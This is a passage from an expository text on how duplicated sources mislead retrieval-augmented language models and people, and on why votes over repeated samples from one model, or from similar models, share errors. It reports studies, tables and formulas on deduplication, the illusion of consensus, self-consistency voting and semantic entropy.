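In the handoff tests, the researchers chose which pages each model would read, but in ordinary use a search system chooses them and may return several versions of the same document. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system fetches documents and places them in a language model's prompt before the model answers a question. Developers use this method to give models recent or specialised information and to reduce invented answers. However, the model's answer can then depend on how many times the same source turns up in the search.

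### How copies fill a prompt

A typical system cuts its documents into passages and turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too and scores every passage by the cosine of the angle between the two:

similarity = (q · d)/(|q| |d|)

Here q is the question's vector and d is the passage's. The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The system puts the highest-scoring passages, often about ten, in the prompt.

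This score compares each passage with the question but not with the other passages. Near-copies have nearly the same vector, so they get nearly the same score and rank together. Suppose a news agency's story about a factory fire scores 0.82, twelve newspaper reprints of it score between 0.80 and 0.82, and an inspector's report that contradicts it scores 0.78. If the prompt has room for ten passages, the model reads ten versions of the agency's story, all in agreement, and the inspector's report is left out because it ranks fourteenth.

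The copies make the story look better supported than it is, and they displace the evidence against it. In the memory experiment, saved copies of an old record also displaced a correction.

Some collections contain far more repetition than others. In *RARE*, Cho and Lee (2026) broke documents into single facts and measured what share of those facts also appeared in another passage. The share was 63.2% in American companies' annual filings, 49.7% in patents, 25.1% in US federal law and 1.4% in a sample of Wikipedia.

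They also tested how often a strong search system could find everything needed for a question that combined four facts. Within the top ten results, it succeeded for 66.4% of the Wikipedia questions, 27.9% of the patent questions, 8.5% of the finance questions and 5.0% of the legal questions. Any passage containing the right fact counted as correct, so each failure meant that at least one needed fact was missing from those results. Repetition can't be the only cause, because the legal documents repeated fewer facts than the patents or financial filings. But the legal documents were the most alike in overall wording and subject, which also makes it hard to pick out the right passage.

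### Copying in the news

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) measured copying in a random sample of 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019. It split the first 2,000 characters of each article into overlapping runs of five words, and counted two articles from different outlets as near-copies if at least 60% of the runs found in either article appeared in both. By this test, 18.9% of the articles had a near-copy at another outlet.

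The true figure is probably higher. The sample held only about 28% of the full collection, and for many copies, the matching article was missing from it. The test also can't detect thoroughly reworded articles, which require other methods.

The researchers then labelled 150 of the matched pairs, with help from an AI assistant, to find out why the articles were alike.

| Reason for the match | Pairs |
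|---|---|
| Same news-agency story | 52 |
| Outlets with the same owner | 40 |
| Other syndicated material | 22 |
| Same press release | 8 |
| One outlet republished the other's article | 1 |
| False match | 27 |

The false matches came from standard text such as login pages. When the researchers removed this text first, 97% of the remaining matches in the labelled sample were real, and the overall share of copied articles was still 18.9%. Of about 12,200 groups of near-copies, about 7,500 involved just two outlets, and 165 involved more than ten.

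### Three copies against one report

The same researchers tested whether language models treat copies as confirmation. They used 80 false claims about invented people, such as where someone was born, so that the answers could not be in any model's training data. Each model read one or more short reports from invented outlets and judged the claim True or False. Without any reports, no model answered True for more than 1% of the claims.

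| Judge | 1 report | 3 copies | 10 copies | 3 copies, with a note that they are one source | 3 reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 44% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 50% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 0% | 100% |

Copies had a large effect on Llama 3.2 and phi4, two fairly small models that can run on a local computer. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after one report, so copies could have little further effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 64% to 76% was small enough that it could be due to chance.

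A judge might reasonably give some weight to the second and third reports in this test, because each report was a single sentence and three reporters could easily use the same words to say that someone was born in Lima. A fairer test is the version with a note saying that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. The note made no significant difference to Llama 3.2 or phi4, so these two judges double-counted.

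In another version, judges could also answer Unsure. After one report, phi4 answered True to 33% of the claims and Unsure to the rest, but after three copies of the report it answered True to 96%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's True answers rose from 11% to 59%. The copies therefore affected even Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose answers barely changed when it could choose only True or False.

Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted claims less often when given ten copies of a report than when given three. Part of phi4's drop came from long answers that ran out of space before reaching a verdict, but its acceptance rate was still only 61% with those answers excluded. Prompt length doesn't explain phi4's drop, because it accepted 93% of claims when three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports. Prompt length might explain Llama 3.2's drop, since its acceptance rate fell to 40% in the same test. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no drop,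 so the pattern doesn't hold for all language models.

Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected in response to the one-source note. It accepted none of the claims, although it had accepted about 64% after a single report and should have accepted the same share if it counted the copies once. It also rejected every true claim about invented people that came with the note. When it could answer Unsure, it did so for every claim with the note, which is more reasonable. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the story, so a mistaken note could make it reject accurate news.

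The researchers also tried a table listing each report's original source, without any instruction. Acceptance fell to 1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 49% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 42% for Llama 3.2, but was still 88% for phi4. A false note that the copies were independent did not significantly change any judge's answers.

### A trusted source against a repeated one

Documents in a prompt often disagree, and the model has to choose between them. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied how 13 open models make this choice. They gave each model two tables about the same invented person, place or thing. The tables differed in one fact, such as a person's nationality. They measured how the probability of each answer changed when they named a source for each table.

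Rankings of source credibility were mostly the same across models, with government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users lower. Repeating a claim could reverse this order. The researchers set a government agency's claim against one from social media users, and presented the users' claim in three ways.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in the models' preference |
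|---|---|
| Two identical tables, from two users | 33.9 points |
| One table, naming both users | 6.2 points |
| Two identical tables, from the same user | 30.0 points |

Every model switched to favouring the social media claim when it appeared in two tables, even when one user had posted both. The models still favoured the government's claim when a single table named two users. Repeating the text therefore had much more effect than increasing the number of people it came from.

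Metales and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 accepted 71% of the claims when the three copies came from different outlets, but none when all three carried the same outlet's name. Schuster and colleagues, however, found that the same version of Llama favoured the repeated claim even when both copies came from one user. The tasks may explain the difference. Schuster and colleagues made the model choose between two rival answers, so a small effect could decide the outcome, whereas Metales and colleagues let it reject a claim outright.

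Schuster and colleagues also told the models to consider the credibility of each source and not to let simple repetition influence their choice. These instructions reduced the effect of repetition but usually didn't restore the original order of trust.

Further training worked better. The researchers trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, so that its answer when a table appeared twice matched the original model's answer when the table appeared once. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by 78% when a government agency and a social media user disagreed. It also worked for kinds of source that had not appeared in training.

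After training, the model's responses differed less between two users who each had a table and two users who shared one. That is right if one user copied the other, but two people who discovered the same fact separately should count for more than one. The experiment didn't include evidence that users had worked independently, so it can't show whether the trained model would still give weight to independent agreement.

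### Paraphrases against distinct documents

Copies in a search result are often reworded. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) compared paraphrases of one document with several different documents. It introduced GroupQA, a set of 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable. Each question comes with about nine paragraphs from the web, split almost evenly between the two sides.

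Naphade recorded a model's answer without any documents, then kept adding paragraphs that opposed that answer until it changed or the prompt contained ten of them. In one version the paragraphs came from different web pages, and in the other they were paraphrases of a single paragraph. The results are averages over 200 questions.

| Model | Answers flipped by distinct paragraphs | Paragraphs needed | Answers flipped by paraphrases | Paragraphs needed |
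|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 1.52 | 76.5% | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 1.44 | 75.6% | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 1.27 | 69.8% | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 1.34 | 73.7% | 1.95 |

Paraphrases flipped more answers than distinct paragraphs did in every model, but it took more paraphrases to flip an answer. In Llama-3.1-70B, distinct paragraphs were more persuasive when there were only one or two, but paraphrases became more persuasive as the number grew. The second column of each pair covers only answers that flipped.

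The comparison may favour paraphrases. The average question has only four or five paragraphs on each side, so the distinct ones may have run out, whereas more paraphrases could always be added. Naphade also removed web addresses and dates, so the text was the models' only evidence that paragraphs shared an origin.

Repetition had less effect when the prompt already contained one paragraph from each side. In that case, Llama-3.1-70B gave distinct paragraphs relatively more weight, although paraphrases sometimes still had more influence on smaller models. This suggests that a search system could reduce the problem by looking for documents that contradict each other.

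Asking a model to explain its answer may not reveal which documents influenced it. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document's removal would change its answer most, then removed each document in turn to check. The model's choice was correct for 26% of the questions, compared with about 11% for random guessing.

### Two papers from one trial

Two documents can share a source even when neither copies the other's text. A large clinical trial often leads to several papers, such as a first report, a study of side effects and a long-term follow-up. The later papers may contain new results, but they cover the same patients, so anything unusual about those patients would affect all the papers. Reviewers of medical evidence therefore group the papers from each trial and count them as one study.

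Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested whether language models do this. In one example, the claim was that the drug erenumab reduces migraines, and the first piece of evidence was the main report of a trial called STRIVE. The researchers then offered a later analysis of STRIVE and the report of a separate trial, ARISE.

When they asked GPT-5.5 which paper was independent of the first, it was right in all ten attempts. In separate conversations, they gave it the first report and the later STRIVE analysis and asked it to assess the evidence as a whole. It wrongly marked the later analysis as independent corroboration in all five attempts. The results were the same for an asthma drug and a kidney-disease drug. GPT-5.5 made this mistake only when the second paper had different text, and it handled exact repeats of a passage correctly.

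The researchers tried a remedy on two more topics, HIV treatment and lung cancer. They labelled each paper with its trial and told the model to combine papers from the same trial before judging the evidence.

| Topic | GPT-5.5 credited the same trial twice | With papers grouped by trial | Still credited a separate trial when grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 4 of 5 attempts | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
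| Lung cancer | 4 of 5 attempts | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Grouping was less reliable in smaller models. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B still counted the same trial twice in every attempt. Ministral-3-8B stopped double-counting for lung cancer but gave no usable answers for HIV.

These results cover only five medical topics. Repeated attempts on the same topic show how consistent a model is, but they can't replace more topics, just as 40 cells from one mouse can't replace more mice. The question about independence also pointed the model to where the papers came from, while the request for an overall assessment did not. GPT-5.5 could clearly make the distinction but didn't apply it without a further instruction.

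### One report per source

If a model doesn't reliably discount copies, the system can remove them before the model reads anything. Metales and colleagues tested this in a simulated 30-day news stream with reports of 500 true claims and 171 false ones. Whenever a judge accepted a claim, a small language model trained on it. Each false claim came from one original report with ten exact copies, while each true claim had one to three independent sources, some of which also had copies.

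The judge received either all the reports of a claim or only the earliest report from each group of detected copies. The simulated detector missed 8% of copies, a rate taken from the researchers' tests on lightly edited articles.

| Judge | False claims accepted, all reports | False claims accepted, one per group | True claims accepted, all reports | True claims accepted, one per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
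| Llama 3.2 | 56% | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| phi4 | 57% | 33% | 51% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 65% | 85% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 47% | 69% | 67% |

Removing copies helped all four judges, with few true claims lost. It helped Gemini 2.5 Flash least, because that judge tended to accept even a single report. Some of the false claims in this table contradicted well-known facts, and the judges were more likely to reject those claims.

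Simple counting rules did much worse. A rule that accepted any claim with three reports let in every copied falsehood but only a quarter of the true claims. A rule that required two separate groups of reports still let in 57% of the falsehoods. That matches the chance that the detector would miss at least one of ten copies and treat it as a new source:

1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 0.57

Under this rule, anyone spreading a false claim can make it more likely to be accepted by adding more copies. The rule also rejects every true story that only one outlet has reported.

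The researchers then inserted the claims into 15,084 real news articles and ran real detectors on them. With one report per group, phi4 accepted 9% of the copied falsehoods instead of 57%, and Llama 3.2 accepted 7% instead of 56%. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers had used the same text-matching method to find the copied articles.

With the copies removed, Phi4 accepted 2.4 percentage points fewer true claims, and Llama 3.2 accepted 10 points fewer. Llama 3.2 had apparently accepted many true claims, like the false ones, merely because they were repeated.

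Removing copies did not help when two sources agreed to publish the same false claim in separately written articles. Phi4 accepted about 61% of these claims with or without this step. Text matching also failed on articles that a language model had reworded, but a detector that compared names and numbers caught most of them.

Most of the damage in the simulated stream came from the judge's decision rather than from repeated training. The small model learned 86% of the falsehoods about invented people when it trained on every report without a judge, and 83% when it trained on each claim only once. The frequency of false texts mattered much more in the *Layer of Truth* experiment described earlier, but there the false texts competed with correct ones about facts the models already knew.

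### The illusion of consensus in people

People can make the same mistake. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) asked 240 people to read short articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four articles saying it would, each citing a different expert, and one saying it wouldn't. A second group read the same articles, but all four favourable ones cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side.

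On a 100-point scale, people who read articles citing four different experts were 15 points more confident than the third group, and people who read articles citing one expert four times were 13 points more confident. The two-point difference could easily be chance. Most participants could identify which experts the articles had cited, so they had not simply overlooked the repetition.

Yousif and colleagues varied the experiment to rule out other explanations. One version replaced the news articles with student essays, because readers might assume that journalists, unlike students, had checked an expert's claims. The result was almost the same. In another version, half the participants said beforehand that articles citing different sources would be more believable than articles citing one. Even in this half, one repeated expert raised confidence by 14 points and four separate experts raised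 it by 20, which was not a significant difference. Similarly, GPT-5.5 could identify the independent study among clinical trials but didn't use that distinction in its overall assessment.

The illusion nearly disappeared when the claim was about something a witness could see. In a story about a bear at a high school, four witnesses raised confidence by 23 points, but four articles citing one witness raised it by only 4 points.

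Later studies partly explain this. Readers may doubt that several economists are independent, since they could all be using the same data. A 2022 study found that people did favour independent sources when the researchers strongly emphasised the sources' independence.

People also differ in how they respond to shared sources. Alister, Ransom and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity to Online Consensus Effects Within Individuals and Claim Types*, showed 75 people social media posts about 60 different claims. Only about a third responded differently to posts that shared a source and posts that didn't. Of those, three-quarters found separate sources more convincing, and the rest found a shared source more convincing. The same group's *How Convincing Is a Crowd?* (2025) also found that most people were insensitive to whether a consensus came from independent sources.

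The number of repetitions also matters. Most earlier experiments used only three or four. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) showed people up to ten posts supporting genetically modified crops, which cited either a different expert each time or the same one. Confidence rose by a similar amount in both cases over the first few posts, then kept rising for people who saw new experts but levelled off for those who saw the same one. A second experiment, with posts opposing the crops, gave the same pattern.

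According to the effective-number formula, levelling off is the right response to reports that share a source. But people may have levelled off because they grew bored or suspected that someone was trying to persuade them, rather than because they estimated how much the reports overlapped. Both experiments also concerned a single topic on which most people have no strong opinion.

### When repetition is a reasonable cue

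It often makes sense to believe people who agree. *How wise is the crowd* (Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier, 2025) reports six experiments in which people took agreement as a sign that informants were accurate and competent. People rightly relied on agreement less when the informants shared a systematic bias.

An outlet that only repeats a story can still add evidence if it checks the story first, because its decision to reprint the story is then evidence too. Alister and colleagues point out that a source that has convinced several people may be more reliable than one that has convinced nobody else.

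Suppose a news agency's report has a likelihood ratio of 2.33, as in the earlier example of a source that is right 70% of the time. Other outlets independently check the agency's stories before deciding whether to reprint them, and each reprints 90% of the true stories and 50% of the false ones. Each decision to reprint therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8.

| What the reader knows | Odds that the story is true | Probability |
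|---|---|---|
| The agency's report alone | 2.33 | 70% |
| One outlet checked and reprinted it | 4.2 | 81% |
| Two outlets checked and reprinted it | 7.6 | 88% |
| Two reprinted it and a third checked but declined | 1.5 | 60% |

In this example, each reprint adds some evidence, but less than a separate investigation with a ratio of 2.33. If the outlets reprint every story without checking it, the reprints add no evidence and the probability stays at 70%.

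The last row shows why reprints can still mislead even when outlets check the story. A refusal to publish has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which more than cancels the evidence from the two reprints. But a search system finds only published articles, so a reader or language model would normally see the two reprints and never learn of the refusal.

We also need to know how outlets came to repeat a story, because an outlet may reprint it under a contract without checking the facts again. In the sample of matched news articles, 114 of the 123 real matches involved a news agency, a shared owner or other syndicated material. Outlets often have standing arrangements to use such articles.

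## Votes among repeated samples from one model

The outlets in those examples repeated a story someone else had written. Repetition can also come from a single language model, when a developer asks it the same question many times and treats each answer as a separate report.

The answers differ because a language model chooses each word, or piece of a word, partly at random. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced self-consistency voting, which makes use of this variation. The developer prompts the model to reason step by step, samples many responses, and returns the most common final answer. The vote counts only the final answers, not the reasoning behind them.

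The rationale for voting was that a hard problem usually has several routes to its one right answer, while mistakes lead to many different wrong ones. Voting improved all four language models in the original tests, and it still helps small models. It raised the average score of several small models on four benchmarks from 48.6% to 53.2% in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The gain was 6.6 points on school maths problems, where the models already scored 74%, but only 0.8 points on competition problems, where they scored 12%.

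A 1785 theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet also made voting over more samples look like a reliable way to improve accuracy. He showed that if voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) reports that the winners of the first two AI Mathematical Olympiad contests made 48 and 64 attempts at each problem.

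### What more samples reveal

In one sense the samples are independent. For a fixed model, question and settings, each possible answer has a definite probability, and each sample is drawn from that distribution without affecting the next. Taking more samples gives a more precise estimate of those probabilities, just as tossing a biased coin more often gives a more precise estimate of its bias.

Nowak (2025), in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*, writes p for the probability that a model answers yes to a yes-or-no question. The model's self-consistency error is then

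min(p, 1−p)

This is the chance that a new sample disagrees with the model's more common answer. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so we could measure p almost perfectly with thousands of samples and still not know whether yes is correct.

Condorcet's result requires conditional independence, which samples from one model lack because we don't know in advance how hard a question will be for the model. If one sample is wrong, the question is probably hard for that model, so its next answer to the same question is more likely to be wrong too.

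Suppose a model answers questions with two options. It is right nine times in ten on 70% of the questions, and three times in ten on the other 30%. A single sample is right 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 72% of the time. A majority vote of 25 samples is right on almost all the easier questions but on fewer than 2% of the harder ones, so its accuracy is about 70%. If the errors were independent, the vote would be right about 99% of the time.

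| Samples in the vote | Accuracy if errors were independent | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0% | 72.0% |
| 3 | 80.9% | 74.5% |
| 5 | 86.2% | 74.3% |
| 11 | 94.2% | 72.3% |
| 25 | 99.0% | 70.5% |
| No limit | 100% | 70.0% |

A small vote raises accuracy by correcting occasional errors on the easier questions, but a larger one lowers it because it also removes the correct answers that occasionally occur by luck on the harder questions. In this example, the correctness of any two samples has a correlation of 0.375, so under the effective-number formula 25 samples are equivalent to only 2.5 independent ones.

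The error in confidence can be much larger than the error in accuracy. Suppose 17 of the 25 samples choose option A and 8 choose option B, and the two options were equally likely beforehand. A reader who treats the samples as independent reports, each right 72% of the time, calculates odds of (0.72/0.28)⁹ for A, or about 4,900 to 1. But on the easier questions the right answer usually gets 22 or 23 votes. A majority of 17 is typical of the harder questions, where most of the votes are wrong, so the correct odds are about 38 to 1 against A.

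A reader who knew the mix of questions could use the size of the majority to judge how likely its answer is to be right, but only because the model's wrong majorities in this example are smaller than its right ones. If the model were wrong nine times in ten on the harder questions, the wrong majorities would be as large as the right ones, and the reader could not tell them apart with any number of samples.

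### When the most common answer is wrong

Real wrong majorities seem to arise in much the same way. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used some of a model's runs to estimate how often it gave each answer to a question. They then simulated independent draws at those rates and compared the results with a run they had left out. For five models with public weights, the simulation reproduced nearly all the agreement in wrong majorities.

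For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81–93% of the agreement on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and 59–78% on competition mathematics. The GPT-4.1 samples came from many people who wrote their own prompts, so the model's preferences may have differed from run to run. A simulation that allowed for such differences accounted for the remaining agreement.

If a model's most common answer is wrong, a vote over many samples will almost always return it. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often this happens by sampling two small, older models 64 times on each GPQA Diamond question.

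| Model | Accuracy of one sample | Accuracy of a vote of 64 | Questions on which voting lowered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2% | 36.9% | 56.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 27.3% | 31.3% | 65.7% |

Voting made the models less accurate on most questions but slightly more accurate overall. This is possible because the gains can be larger than the losses. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and a wrong one 40% of the time, a large vote can lower its accuracy on that question by at most 30 points. If those two figures are reversed, the vote can raise its accuracy by 60 points. The largest loss on any question was 47 points, and the largest gain was 70. Llama's results are less informative than Qwen's, because guessing at random would score 25%.

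Voting corrects fewer errors in more capable models. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* took five samples per question on the American law-school admission test. In its 2026 results, GPT-5 gave the same answer all five times on 97.4% of the questions in one official test. When leading models were wrong, they usually chose the same wrong option every time. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, voting corrected 18 of GPT-5's answers and made no correct answers wrong. Voting raised small models' scores by 3.9 to 4.9 percentage points because their answers varied more.

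A model can repeat an error even when the wording of the material changes. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that process mortgage applications, has two sets of documents for each question. A model was 3.0 to 10.7 times as likely to err on the second set after an error on the first as after a correct answer. Some of that increase must come from the questions themselves, since a hard case is hard in both versions. *MortarBench* attributes most of the errors to stable false beliefs rather than chance.

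### Agreement as a sign of confidence

Besides using agreement among samples to choose an answer, many developers use it to decide when to trust a model and when to pass a question to a person. They also use it as a reward in training. These uses assume that a model's samples agree more when the model is right.

When a model's repeated samples agree, their shared answer is more likely to be correct, but the relationship is weak. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) uses 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate computer-science course collected from three versions of GPT-4.1, with 50 samples for each question in each run. The rank correlation between a model's agreement with itself and the correctness of its majority answer ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. It was positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt type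 and test.

The most consistent model, GPT-4.1, was slightly less accurate on GPQA Diamond than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. At least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. Some of the agreement was unrelated to the science. When Ding shuffled the answer options for 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and both models tended to avoid option D whatever it contained. A few questions may also have had the wrong official answer.

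Agreement looks more useful when a model is usually right. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions. Most of their comparisons used altered versions of a question, such as paraphrases, translations or reordered options, instead of plain repeats. They scored the consistency of the answers from 0 to 1, with 0.8 as the threshold for high consistency.

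| Consistency of the answers | Cases | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or higher | 20,792 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 2,378 | 801 | 33.7% |

Inconsistent answers were almost six times as likely to be wrong as consistent ones, so consistency was a useful signal. But the consistent group was so much larger that it contained 60% of all the errors. In 78% of the consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. Keeping only consistent answers would reduce the error rate by about a third, but the remaining errors would be the ones that more samples are least likely to expose.

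Agreement can also save computation without improving accuracy. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once the answers reach a consensus. The rule used 60% fewer samples than always taking 50, with the same error rate. Bahuguna tried taking eight samples first, accepting the most common answer if at least six agreed, and otherwise voting with 64. This used about a third fewer samples than always voting with 64, and accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points.

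The probability that a model assigns to its own answer didn't help to choose between samples either. Bahuguna looked at Qwen samples that disagreed with the majority answer. When writing these answers, the model typically favoured its chosen letter over the next most likely one by odds of at least 780 million to one. Bahuguna suggests that the reasoning has already settled the answer by then, so the probability shows only which letter follows from the preceding text.

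### Counting meanings instead of words

Simple voting doesn't work well for answers in free text, because "Paris" and "It's the French capital" would count as different answers. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, first groups the samples by meaning. If a fraction p of the samples falls into a group, then

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

The sum runs over all the groups. If eight of ten samples mean 1912 and two mean 1921, the entropy is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50. If all ten mean 1912, the entropy is zero, even if the wording differs. If all ten have different meanings, it is 2.30.

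High semantic entropy is a useful warning that a model may be inventing an answer, because invented details often change from one sample to the next. But it also measures only what the model tends to say, so if a model has learned a false date and always repeats it, the entropy of its answers is zero.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites a 2025 test by Hexiang Tan and colleagues that separated self-consistent errors from inconsistent ones. They took fifteen samples per question and called an error self-consistent if every sample gave a wrong answer with the same meaning. They then measured how well semantic entropy distinguished each kind of error from correct answers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. A score slightly below chance makes sense because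 some correct answers vary a little in meaning, while self-consistent errors by definition do not.

### Reasoning modes and varied prompts

Many newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Althoubi tested how this affects agreement by using Qwen3 models, whose reasoning mode can be turned on or off. The weights are the same in both modes, so differences in training can't explain the results. The study also included four other models for comparison and collected 74,944 samples in all on five benchmarks.

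For each question, Althoubi calculated the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers are the same. If there are n wrong answers and nₐ of them give answer a, this chance is

Σ nₐ(nₐ−1)/[n(n−1)]

If three of four wrong answers match, it is (3 × 2)/(4 × 3) = 0.5. Turning reasoning on raised the average in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes on five benchmarks. For the smaller model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on a set of mathematics problems and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA Diamond. The result held in nine of nine comparisons limited to questions on which both modes made at least two errors. (The tenth had too few such questions.)

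This should make voting less effective, because matching errors can win a vote and scattered ones usually can't. But reasoning also made the models right more often, and the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from an average of 36.9% to 13.6%. On the mathematics set, voting among eight samples gained about a quarter of the accuracy still available above that of a single sample, with or without reasoning. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed either.

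Althoubi also tested seven methods of giving more weight to the samples that seemed most confident, on five benchmarks and eight models (counting each Qwen3 mode as a separate model). The weighted vote was not significantly better than an ordinary vote in any of the 280 combinations, and the two chose the same answer 98.5% of the time.

Another possible remedy is to make the samples less alike by varying the prompt. Nitarach tested this on 50 problems in the third AI Mathematical Olympiad contest, using an open model from OpenAI and eight attempts per problem. Some attempts used the original prompt, while others told the model to try small cases first, work backwards, or identify the type of problem before solving it. The model solved 40, 40 and 38 problems with three mixtures of these prompts, and an average of 39.3 over 21 runs with the original prompt for all eight attempts.

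Nitarach had only one result for each mixture, while the results of the 21 ordinary runs ranged from 34 to 42. The experiment therefore shows no reliable benefit, but it couldn't have detected a small one. Each alternative prompt also did worse on average than the original when used for all eight attempts, so any gain from variety would have had to make up for weaker answers.

Nitarach's explanation is that random sampling had already made the errors independent, and the paper reports negative correlations between attempts as evidence. But its formula always gives −1/(N−1) for N attempts. With eight attempts, it gives −0.143 whether one or seven were correct, so these figures give no information about the errors. To see the correlation, we have to compare different problems, because attempts at the same problem share its difficulty.

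The right answer was often among the samples but lost the vote. The contest's organisers report that twenty attempts by this model included at least one correct answer on about 45.5 of the 50 problems. Nitarach's best vote solved 42. Checking the reasoning could recover part of this gap. Yang and colleagues built a system that finds the points where lines of reasoning diverge and asks a model to judge which branch is better supported. With groups of small models, it scored about 3 percentage points higher than majority voting.

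### Many readings of one document

The samples discussed so far drew only on what the model learned in training. When the model also reads a document, its samples can share errors from the document as well as the model's own errors. Bara measured both kinds of error in an experiment with a small language model.

The model read short memos about invented companies and estimated each company's quarterly revenue. Each memo stated one part of the revenue directly, gave a second as a percentage of the first, and gave a third as growth since the previous quarter, so the model had to calculate the total. Bara made the figures in each memo differ from the company's true revenue by a random amount. Every reading of a memo therefore shared that memo's error, but calculation errors could vary between readings.

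Bara took up to 32 readings of one memo for each of 300 companies and combined them as if they were independent. Coverage of the stated 95% intervals fell from 0.940 with one reading to 0.263 with 32, below the 0.381 in Bara's simulation.

The low coverage came from shared sources rather than the number of reports. In a second test, Bara always used 16 reports but varied the number of separate memos they came from. When all the reports came from one memo, the intervals that assumed independence had a coverage of 0.400. When each report came from its own memo, the independence assumption was correct and coverage was 0.927, the same as that of a method that accounted for shared sources.

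Knowing which reports shared a memo did not completely solve the problem. A method that accounted for the memo's error but treated the calculation errors as independent still had coverage as low as 0.850. Those errors had a correlation of 0.719. The model's arithmetic was unreliable, and a model that gets a calculation wrong once is likely to get it wrong again.

This correlation limits what rereading can achieve. The earlier formula for a shared source, with σ² for the variance of the source's error and ν² for that of the reading error, assumed that reading errors were independent. If they have a correlation of γ, it becomes, for m readings,

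variance of the average = σ² + γν² + (1−γ)ν²/m

Only the last term shrinks as m grows. Bara estimated σ² as 2,519 and ν² as 5,108 from a separate set of companies, which gives

variance of the average = 2,519 + 3,673 + 1,435/m

One reading has a variance of about 7,627, and unlimited readings would reduce it only to 6,191. Any number of readings by this model is therefore worth at most about 1.23 independent reports, the ratio of the two variances. If the reading errors had been independent, the limit would have been about three reports.

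The real averages followed this pattern. Their variance fell by 18% from one reading to 32, as the formula predicts, whereas it would have fallen by 65% if the reading errors had been independent. When Bara included the correlation, coverage stayed between 0.940 and 0.953 for every number of readings. Bara decided to test this correction only after the simpler method had failed, but took all the correction's settings from the separate companies.

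The exact ceiling applies only to this model and task, since Bara used one small model and artificial memos. A model with better arithmetic could have a smaller reading error, which would leave the memo's error as the main limit. The correction depends on a record of which memo each report came from, and Bara found that similarity in the reports' wording was a poor substitute for that record.

### Models from different companies

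Taking votes from different models removes some of the error that samples from a single model share, but less than one might expect, because different companies train their models on much of the same public text and often by similar methods.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choices would have matched a third of the time. On a second set, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company matched more often, as did more accurate models, even when from different companies.

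The higher rate among accurate models may be partly due to the questions they still get wrong, which could contain especially tempting wrong options or mistakes in the official answers. Whatever the cause, the effect is the same for someone who wants a second opinion. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's work, the marker tended to overrate models weaker than itself, because it accepted any mistake it also made.

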